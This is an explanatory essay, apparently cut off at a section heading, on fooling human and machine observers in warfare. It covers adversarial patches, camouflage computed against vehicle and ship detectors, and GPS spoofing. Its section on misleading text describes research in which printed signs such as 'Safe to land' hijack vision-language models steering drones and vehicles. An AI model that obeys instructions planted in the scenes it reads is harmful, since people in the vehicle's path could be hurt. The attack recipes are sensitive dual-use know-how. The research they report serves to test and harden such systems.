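# Deceiving Machine Perception and Deceiving Human Observers

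## What does it mean to deceive a human or a machine observer?

Military deception means making an opponent overlook something real or believe in something false, and then act on the mistake. For most of the history of war, the observer to fool was a person, such as a sentry, a submarine captain at a periscope, or an analyst studying aerial photographs. Armed forces now use software to examine images before a person does. The US military's Project Maven applies computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, to drone video. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US military press account of an exercise by the Army's V Corps, describes how the Maven Smart System flags enemy vehicles in thousands of hours of surveillance footage so that analysts don't have to watch it themselves.

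An enemy who wants to hide a tank, or draw fire onto a dummy one, has to consider both machine and human observers. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the commander behind it. Maurin served at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument. He says that he has proposed, but not observed, the effect on automated classifiers.

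Human and machine observers perform the same three tasks. Detection is noticing that something is there, classification is determining what kind of thing it is (a tank, a bus), and identification is determining whose it is or which one it is. A deceiver can disrupt any of these tasks and leave the others intact.

### Hiding the real, showing the false

The usual terms for deception come from Barton Whaley, a scholar of stratagem, who divided it into hiding the real and showing the false. Marine Corps major John LeHockey described this division in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989), and Pappa and Dirie (2025) still build on it in their work on cyber deception.

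A deceiver can hide something by masking it, so that it blends into its surroundings, or by repackaging it as something else, as when soldiers put a canvas truck over a tank. A deceiver can also dazzle, leaving the thing in view but using noise and confusion to keep the observer from making sense of it. Ways to show something false include mimicking (making one thing imitate another), inventing (rubber tanks, false radio traffic, the fictitious army under George Patton opposite Calais in 1944) and what Whaley called decoying, which meant diverting attention. Soldiers mostly use "decoy" more narrowly, for a false object or signature meant to pass for a real target. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land-force commanders, quotes the official US definition, which covers imitations that deceive "surveillance devices" as well as ones that mislead "evaluation".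 The definition already included both machine and human observers in 2012.

An observer can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to report a real target, and a false alarm is a report of a target that is not there or is not what it seems. These errors roughly match the two aims of deception, since hiding is meant to cause misses and showing is meant to cause false alarms, but some tricks cause both at once. In the Vietnam War, American F-4 Phantoms used electronic disguise to pass for slower F-105s on a standard bombing run. North Vietnamese MiGs came up to attack them, and the Phantoms shot down seven in 12 minutes, by LeHockey's account. The defenders had detected the aircraft but misidentified their type, so they missed a flight of fighters and reported a flight of bombers in the same judgement.

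### From scene to decision

Before someone decides whether to fire on an object, a sensor records the scene, software sorts the recording, and a person reviews the software's output. Deception can enter at any of these steps or at the decision itself.

A deceiver can alter the scene with paint, netting or a dummy. Robitaille writes that a good dummy must have the right visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures and stand where the real object would. In 1999, Serbian forces gave away some of their decoys by placing them where there were no roads. A deceiver can also target the sensor by spoofing, which means transmitting a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two kinds of attack on the software by their timing. A test-time adversary alters the input to a finished model, for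 instance with a pattern computed to make it err. A training-time adversary tampers with the data before the model learns from them, which is called data poisoning.

Deceivers can also target people directly, without involving an image classifier. On his first night in the Pokrovsk command post, in January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call for help from a trench, knowing that Russian troops were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and a third, unarmed person coming out of a bunker to check the position. The call exploited what the listeners expected to hear, and the Ukrainian side learned from their reaction who held the trench.

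The last link is the decision. An observer can believe a deception and still not act as the deceiver wanted. Dudley Clarke, who planned British deceptions in the Second World War, recalled convincing the Italians in Abyssinia that an attack was coming from the south. The British wanted the Italians to send troops south, but they pulled back there and reinforced the north, where the real attack was due. Afterwards, Clarke made it a rule to ask generals what they wanted the enemy to do, never what they wanted the enemy to think.

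When software screens data for a human reviewer, the reviewer may throw out a false alarm but usually never sees a miss. In a 2022 article on disguising warships from algorithms, the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that unmanned systems will alert operators only when they find a target they have been trained to find, and that the volume of data will push people into checking outputs instead of inputs. Even an alert reviewer will therefore catch almost no misses unless someone also samples the raw feed.

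### Scores and thresholds

An image classifier scores a whole picture against each label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, stresses how much this limits the answer: a person can describe a strange pattern as bars on a swirling background, but a classifier without such a label has to return the best fit it has, perhaps "crossword puzzle".

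An object detector draws boxes around parts of the picture and gives each box a class and a confidence score, which represents how likely the box is to contain an object of that class. Testers count a box as correct if it overlaps well enough with the box marking the object's true location. They usually measure overlap, as in *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images*, by dividing the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together.

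The system discards most boxes because they score below a confidence threshold set by the user. *Performance Evaluation of an Object Detection Model Using Drone Imagery* describes how raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A deceiver can therefore hide a vehicle by lowering its score below the threshold, without making it look like a bush. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.4 is enough.

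Published test results can be misleading. Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Confidence Score* that developers chasing benchmark records use fairly low confidence thresholds, because the standard metrics do not penalise large numbers of false alarms. A user for whom each false alarm wastes a missile or an hour of an analyst's time would choose a higher threshold, which may change how the models rank.

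Human observers make the same trade-off, but without an explicit setting to adjust. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and entered psychology in the 1950s, separates two properties of any observer. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell targets from everything else, and bias is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting one. A sentry reports fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime because the sentry's threshold is lower, not because the sentry hears better, so the sentry also mistakes more harmless noises for threats.

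The trade-off between missed targets and false alarms is harsher when targets are rare, because even an observer that seems excellent can make more false reports than true ones. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a camera and 10 of them are military. An observer, human or machine, that catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will make 9 true reports and about 10 false ones (1% of 990 is 9.9).

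The theory also predicts what happens when this observer's threshold moves. In its simplest version, the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For the observer above that is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. Holding *d′* there and shifting only the threshold gives these averages:

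| Threshold | Military vehicles caught (of 10) | Missed | False alarms (of 990) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 99.6% |
| As in the example | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Lenient | 9.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Reports nothing at all | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |

The bottom row shows that accuracy can be misleading. An observer that never reports anything has higher accuracy than one that finds nine targets in ten, because accuracy weights all errors equally and civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1.

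The table also shows how decoys can cause misses. If an enemy scatters so many dummies that the operators can't keep up with the false alarms, they may raise the threshold. They will then miss two real vehicles they used to catch, even though nobody hid them.

### Average and worst-case error

So far the vehicles have been ordinary ones, driving past with no thought of the camera. An error rate measured on such inputs is an average error. The worst-case error is the rate on inputs that an adversary has chosen, and it can be very different for the same observer. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives the standard definitions for a classifier *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*:

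$$R_{std}(f) = \Pr(f(x) \neq y)$$

$$R_{rob}(f) = \Pr(\exists\, \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon \text{ such that } f(x+\delta) \neq y)$$

The first is the chance that the classifier gets a random image wrong. In the second, δ is a change the attacker makes to the image and ε caps how far any single pixel value may move. An image counts as lost if even one permitted change produces an error. It does not matter how rare such changes are, because the definition assumes that the attacker will find one. (The cap is a convention of laboratory work. Nobody painting a tank has to keep the paint invisible.)

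If the enemy in the earlier example finds a paint scheme that hides 9 of the 10 military vehicles among the 1,000, the observer makes 9 misses and about 10 false alarms. It is no longer of any use, but its overall accuracy has only fallen from 98.9% to 98.1%, which few people reading a monthly report would notice.

Average accuracy is not enough to determine which of two observers is safer against an enemy. Suppose one misjudges 1% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacked ones, while another misjudges 5% and 20%. The first makes fewer errors overall only if the enemy tampers with less than about 5% of the inputs. Even then, its overall error rate makes it look safer than it is, because an enemy targets the inputs that matter.

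Making a machine observer harder to deceive involves a trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training, which minimises average error, as accurate but brittle, and training against worst-case changes as robust but conservative. It proposes training models to withstand most changes instead of all of them. That standard seems sensible for rain and camera noise, but it offers less protection against an opponent who is searching for the changes that still fool the model.

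Human observers have no such formula, but their usually sound methods can also fail on a particular input. In 1914 a German general attacked Liège with six brigades, about 20,000 men, drawn from five different corps. Belgian intelligence questioned prisoners, found all five corps represented, and concluded that it faced 150,000 men. Inferring the presence of a whole corps from its prisoners is usually sound, but here it overestimated the attacking force by a factor of more than seven.

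### What a fair comparison holds equal

Two observers with the same average score may also fail on different inputs. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a paper by perception researchers, lists different error patterns, biases and susceptibility to attack among the differences that equal accuracy can hide. Finding these differences requires an experiment that gives both observers the same chance, which is harder to arrange than it looks.

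A model receives every pixel value in an image file, while a person sees only what the screen displays, and sees it sharply only at the centre of gaze. Firestone notes that some of the changes that fool models are too small to alter an ordinary 8-bit display, so a person who seems to resist them was never exposed to them.

Showing a human and a machine the same picture also does not guarantee that they face the same test. In 2016 Shimon Ullman's group cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who were right dropped by 0.71 between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. Machine vision dropped by 0.14 on the same crops, and the group concluded that human vision relies on features that the models lacked. But those crops were at the limit of what people could recognise, and the machine's limit was different. When Funke,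 Borowski and colleagues (2020) reran the search in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, with a neural network choosing its own smallest crops, the network's drop was 0.99.

The same lesson applies to deception. If researchers design an image to fool a model and then show it to people, the people will often seem immune, but nobody has yet tried to design an image to fool them.

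Viewing time matters because a glance and a long look test a person differently, and many models have no equivalent of either. The person and the model also need the same task, with the same permitted answers and the same definition of success. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, American troops used an algorithm and satellite images to find an inflatable tank on their own base. This was a hit in the exercise, but the same output would have been a false alarm in a war. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, add human variables that machine-learning papers tend to leave out, such as fatigue, memory and expertise, and ask researchers to report patterns of false positives and false negatives alongside accuracy.

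The attacker has to be specified as carefully as the observer. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and a black-box attacker does not. The navy that wants to disguise its ships is in a worse position than many laboratory black-box attackers, because it cannot query the enemy's model and has to practise on its own best guess at that model. Nobody has white-box access to a human analyst either, so a deceiver has to work from the analyst's training, habits and hopes, and may spend months on it. If an experiment tests a model with a pattern optimised using full knowledge of that model, but tests human volunteers with a plain camouflage net, it mostly compares two attackers rather than two observers.

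Scientists can compare human and machine observers under equal conditions to find out whether they differ in what they are able to perceive. A commander needs to know how each will perform in the field, where the machine gets every pixel and the analyst may well be tired. A weakness that would disappear under fairer conditions can still get people killed there. The controlled comparison still helps the commander identify the source of a weakness. More time or a better screen may correct an analyst's error, but neither will fix a flaw in what a model has learned.

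## How can an object's appearance defeat machine vision?

Anyone who has a copy of a model can find flaws in what it has learned by adapting the procedure used to train it. During training, a program gives the model labelled images and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

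### Searching for the worst change

The attacker first needs to know which way to move each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image contains this information. It has one entry for every pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, and standard training software can compute it cheaply. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one formula:

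$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker searches a set *S* of permitted changes for the change δ that makes the loss largest. In laboratory work, *S* usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than ε, the cap in the definition of worst-case error.

This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label *y*ₜ and minimizes *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*ₜ), so that the model becomes confident of that label. A navy could use an untargeted attack to keep the model from labeling its frigate as a frigate, or a targeted attack to get it labeled as, for example, a cruise ship.

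The quickest search takes a single step, which moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method and explained its effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights are all about 0.01 in size, and each pixel moves by 0.01. If every pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If the pixels move just as far in random directions, most of the effects cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of camera noise and still fail on a computed change of the same size. In one test, a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error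 got 99% of them wrong after the attack, though people could still read such digits easily.

A stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that an attacker who has the model doesn't need a lucky starting point.

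An attacker can also reuse one overlay on many images instead of searching for a new one each time. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf trained YOLOv3, an object detector, on footage of military and civilian vehicles and computed a single overlay to defeat it. The overlay changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They computed it from vehicles at 1,500 metres and added it to footage shot at other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. There, the median drop in average precision, a score that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, was over 95%. The drop was as large when they computed the overlay from an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV and tested it on seven other vehicles.

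This was a digital attack. The overlay covers the whole frame, so an attacker must gain access to the camera or its video feed, because painting a vehicle changes only the vehicle's surface.

### From image file to painted surface

A pattern computed for one image file tends to stop working when someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. The lighting also changes, the camera adds noise, and the printer gets some colours wrong. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) accounted for this variation when computing the pattern. At each step, their program drew random viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors, simulated how the object would look under them, and adjusted the pattern to improve the average result.

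Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the same idea for a printed sticker that an attacker can put anywhere in a scene:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

The operation *A* takes the patch *p*, rotates or resizes it by *t*, and pastes it into the scene *x* at location *l*. Pr is the probability that the model then gives to ŷ, the label the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over many random scenes, transformations and locations. Because the search covers many scenes, the attacker doesn't need to know where the patch will end up.

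Athalye's group tried their method on a 3D-printed turtle, with "rifle" as the randomly chosen target. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave some other wrong answer 16 times and was right twice. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs out of 100. A pattern generally has to alter the object more to work across a wider range of views.

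A camouflage that works well on average across views can also fail from some of them. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the camera angles at which three earlier vehicle camouflages failed and found that the failures clustered at similar angles, whatever the pattern. They attribute this to the vehicle's shape and the parts the camouflage leaves uncovered. A drone circling a parked car would pass through those angles, so the attacker must consider the worst case too. Their method reconstructs the vehicle in 3D from photographs, separates the colour of the paint from the light falling on it, and concentrates the search for a pattern on the views where the pattern performs worst.

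### Hiding an object or disguising it

Brown and colleagues made a patch, a sticker that causes an image classifier to mislabel a scene. A classifier was 97% confident that a picture of a table with a banana and a notebook on it showed a banana. When they put the sticker on the table, it became 99% confident that the picture showed a toaster. They suggest that the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object could be. Pasting a photograph of a real toaster into the scene instead was much less effective at producing the toaster label.

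Brown's group expected an object detector, by contrast, to report a toaster only where the patch was and to detect everything else as usual. If they were right, a patch of this kind beside a tank would work as a decoy, adding a false alarm without hiding the tank.

To hide the tank, the attacker has to target the tank's own box. Lou and colleagues do this for cars by finding the box that best overlaps the real vehicle and changing the paint to lower that box's confidence score. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, hid aircraft in five photographs by pasting a computed patch onto the middle of each one. Average precision fell from 99.99 to 6.71 out of 100. They also kept the patch's colours close to the aircraft's so that people would be less likely to notice it. But the test was digital, and each patch was made for a single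 photograph.

### Attacking a model without a copy of it

The searches described so far use the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. Van Lier and colleagues list ways an enemy might get it: an insider at a partner organisation, theft over a network, reverse engineering of captured hardware, or the use of an open-source model that anyone can download. They think a successful white-box attack on a well-secured military system is unlikely but could have severe consequences.

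A black-box attacker may be able to query the model by submitting images and seeing how the answers change. An attacker who can't do that has to compute the pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Access to the real model makes attacks considerably more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attacks, and it got 64% of images right when the attacks were computed on other models but only 46% when they were computed using the classifier's own gradients.

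Computing the pattern against several substitute models at once can help it fool a model it wasn't computed against. Brown and colleagues computed patches against four classifiers, and the patches also worked on a fifth. But when they printed a patch and tried it on a commercial phone app, it had some effect only if it filled a large part of the picture.

Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, trained a network to generate patterns for the sides of frigates in photographs. A pattern designed to fool one classifier easily made it label frigates as civilian ships. To affect more classifiers, they trained the generator against four at once, aiming to make all four less confident rather than completely fool one. They concluded that this approach can weaken a wider range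 of classifiers. All four were versions of one design, ResNet, with different numbers of layers, so an enemy's unknown system would be a harder test.

Newer camouflage transfers better, but not to everything. Lou and colleagues computed a pattern to hide a car from YOLOv3 and tested it on that model and several others in a driving simulator. They then printed the pattern on stickers for a toy car. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

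| Detector | Test | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | Simulated | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | Simulated | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | Simulated | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| PVT | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GLIP | Simulated | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DINO | Simulated | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| YOLOv3 | Physical, 1:24 toy car | 0.91 | 0.28 |

The pattern nearly eliminated correct detections by some conventional detectors that were not used in the search for it. It had much less effect on GLIP and DINO, two large models trained for more general use. In the physical test, the camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. That test used only the detector the pattern was made for, so it did not measure whether the pattern also works on others.

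Newer detectors aren't always harder to fool. *VFACamou* (2026) describes textures for hiding people from detectors, computed against Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on that model, 66% on YOLOv8 and 56% on YOLOv9, but only 40% on the older YOLOv3. Printed textures also hid people outdoors, across changes in pose, angle and distance.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle camouflage in digital images cut average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors that the attacker had no access to. In a modest physical test, the experimenters projected the camouflage onto model vehicles fixed to a whiteboard and photographed them with a phone, and detection confidence clearly fell.

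A deceiver who can't test a pattern on the enemy's detector doesn't know whether that detector will behave like YOLOX or like DINO.

### Looking unlike the training data

A cruder method, which requires no model, is to cover a truck in odd panels or bold stripes. This may put the truck out of distribution, meaning that it resembles nothing in the detector's training data. A detector that does well in tests on trucks like those it was trained on may still fail on very different ones. Its confidence may fall, but without a model the deceiver can't choose the error. The detector may miss the truck, call it something else or find it as easily as before.

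In some experiments, arbitrary patterns were tested alongside computed ones and were much less effective. When Wise and Plested pasted a plain white or black patch onto their aircraft, average precision fell to about 69, compared with 6.71 for the computed patch. The plain patches may have lowered precision partly by covering up the aircraft. Løkken and colleagues put checkerboards and pieces of cruise ships on their frigates, and every classifier still confidently labelled the ships as military.

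These are poor tests of the crude method, because a frigate with a checkerboard on its side still looks mostly like a frigate. Repainting the whole ship might work better. The method is cheap and doesn't depend on guessing which model the enemy uses. But it may not work for long, since an enemy who photographs enough of the strange vehicles can add the photographs to the training data.

### Misleading text in the scene

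A written sign can mislead a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Engineers have begun to use these models to make decisions for drones and robots. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 such models in which misleading text in the image lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) investigated whether signs could take control of a vehicle's decisions. Their attacker knew the model's task and standing instructions and could query the model, but had no access to its internals. A program searched for sign wording and colours that worked across many images of a scene. The researchers tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, on choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, driving a car, and finding a particular police car from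 the air.

The researchers first added the signs digitally to images they had not used in the search. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 71% of landing images, 82% of driving images and 91% of police-car images. Without a sign, it did so in at most 2% of cases. For InternVL2.5, the rates were between 51% and 67%, but it also gave the attacker's answer in 15% to 33% of cases without a sign, so the signs account for only part of those rates. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris until the attacker added a "Safe to land" sign to the debris-covered roof. The drone then chose that roof in 92% of runs.

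For a physical test, Burbano's group parked one small robot vehicle in front of another and printed the signs on paper. The correct command for the rear vehicle was to stop. GPT-4o produced a command to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%.

In its written explanations, GPT-4o reported the vehicle in front and mentioned that driving forward could cause a collision, but then took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe to go. The sign therefore changed the model's decision while detection and classification remained correct, whereas an adversarial patch typically corrupts one of the two.

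A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task, good wording in plain colours fooled GPT-4o about 26% of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 73%. With badly chosen words, signs with optimised colours succeeded only 6% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to bystanders who read only English.

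Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new images to its better text recognition. If they are right, greater ability alone won't protect later models. Developers may have trained those models to disregard such signs, but the experiment didn't include any. Text can also do harm without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that slows a robot down by making its model reason for too long.

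### Why are models vulnerable?

A misleading sign exploits an ability that developers wanted the model to have. The reason a computed pattern works is less obvious, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks work because networks behave linearly, so the effects of tiny changes to many pixels add up. For deep networks, this explanation is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an ordinary image and its attacked version lie in a region where the network behaves linearly, and found that they did not. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

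*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that models use real information that people don't. The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. If the label *y* is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average, so that 𝔼[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so models also learn features that are useful but not robust.

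To test this, they slightly altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a trained model assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. Yet a new model trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a harder version, they chose the false labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still classified 43.7% correctly. The tiny alterations must have contained information that also applies to unaltered photographs.

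This would explain why attacks transfer between models, since those trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint cues. Consistent with this, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

Two later papers question how widely this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features at all and instead exploit blind spots specific to one model. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that there may be other causes. The difference matters in war because a blind spot found only in an attacker's substitute model is unlikely to help against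 the enemy's model, while a feature that both models learned might.

Another explanation concerns how networks store information. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using only 512 internal numbers, so it can't give each class a direction of its own. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the resulting overlap, known as superposition. If feature *i* is active with strength *a*ᵢ and the network represents it by the direction **v**ᵢ, then the network's measurement of feature *j* is

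$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature *j*. The sum is interference from the other active features, which increases as their directions overlap more with **v**ⱼ. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate a combination of features that never occurs naturally, so that the interference adds up to a false result.

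In small networks built to have a known amount of overlap, the attacks found by a standard search closely matched the theory's predictions. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also presents it as at least one cause, based on toy models and ResNet-18. Superposition is compatible with the account based on faint cues, because it concerns how a network stores what it learns, while that account concerns what the network learns.

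Models may also rely on different visible cues from people, who tend to go by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a standard classifier a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%. Producing this error required knowing which cue the model favoured, but no gradients. Rather than just making a vehicle look strange, a deceiver with that knowledge could choose a misleading texture without having the model.

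The preference for texture is not built into the networks. Hermann and Chen (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained models to rely mostly on shape by cropping the training pictures less aggressively and adding blur, noise and colour distortion. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way instead of setting them against each other, and found that the older type of network relied mainly on local details of shape. Modern designs and training methods can greatly reduce this reliance. But models for remote sensing, the field that includes satellite imagery, relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did. An army hiding vehicles from overhead cameras may therefore gain more from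 changing the vehicles' surface texture than tests on everyday photographs would suggest.

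## What do false signals and corrupted data do to machines and to people?

A painted pattern works only on a sensor that records surfaces. Ships, drones and air-defence crews also depend on radio signals, which an enemy can fake without altering any object's surface. An enemy can also tamper with the pictures used to train a classifier or those sent to an analyst.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as a GPS set, calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time of sending. The receiver multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite, and four distances let it calculate its position and correct its clock. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals timed to match a different location. Shifting one signal by a millionth of a second changes the apparent distance by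 300 metres. The genuine signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on a nearby coast can overpower them.

In 2026, navigation interference affected thousands of vessels in the Persian Gulf within two weeks of the first US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes displays that showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer who built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008, attributes the false signals to Iran. He says experienced crews soon recognise the false positions and can navigate using binoculars, the shoreline and a radar that doesn't use GPS.

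Other ships' positions are a harder problem. Ships broadcast their positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes the position from the ship's own GPS receiver. A spoofed ship therefore sends a false position to every ship nearby. On an average day, 130 to 150 vessels pass through the strait, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest. A captain who has correctly stopped trusting GPS still can't tell from the electronic chart where the other ships are or what they are about to do. Humphreys says very few captains would take a supertanker through in those conditions.

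The captain and the chart software receive the same false input. The captain can catch an error in the ship's own position by looking at the shore, or by noticing that the plotted position is impossible, such as inside a power plant. An error of a few hundred metres on a dark night would give no such warning. Even an impossible position may not be enough, because it shows that the GPS is wrong but not where the ship is. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, and the law firm HFW relays reports that hostile actors had spoofed its GPS. The ship appeared to its crew to be further south than it was, and at one point 80 kilometres inland.

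The cause of another accident is less clear. On 17 June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz and caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* notes that someone was interfering with GPS in the area at the time, and that AIS tracks show the ships turning towards each other. According to LBC's *Navigational mistake led to oil tanker collision near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational mistake and did not link it to the interference. Both explanations could be true, because a crew can make a mistake by relying on false data. The AIS tracks alone aren't enough to establish the cause, since spoofing corrupts them too.

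A little arithmetic shows how much a shared sensor weakens a human check. Suppose software and a person each misjudge 10% of contacts, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong about only 1% of contacts, so the person catches nine in ten of the software's errors. Now suppose that an enemy corrupts the sensor they share with probability *s*, and that this always misleads both. If *p*ₘ and *p*ₕ are the error rates of the machine and the human on honest inputs, then

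$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = s + (1 - s)\,p_m\,p_h$$

With *s* at 5%, this comes to about 6%, six times the earlier figure. Hiring an analyst who never errs on genuine inputs would only reduce it to 5%.

A drone with nobody aboard may have no second source of information about its position. Ukraine steers some of Russia's Shahed attack drones off course by spoofing their satellite navigation. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* lists spoofing among the cheaper defences, and Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports that it has tricked some of the drones into landing. Russia has responded with two changes, and Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts both among the reasons for the drones' growing success. Newer Shaheds carry 16-element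 antennas that can suppress signals from particular directions, which helps because a spoofer imitates many satellites from one place, so its signals all arrive from the same direction. More of the drones also carry a camera and a modem, so a distant operator can correct the flight path using a view of the ground that false navigation signals don't alter.

### An echo too large for the aircraft

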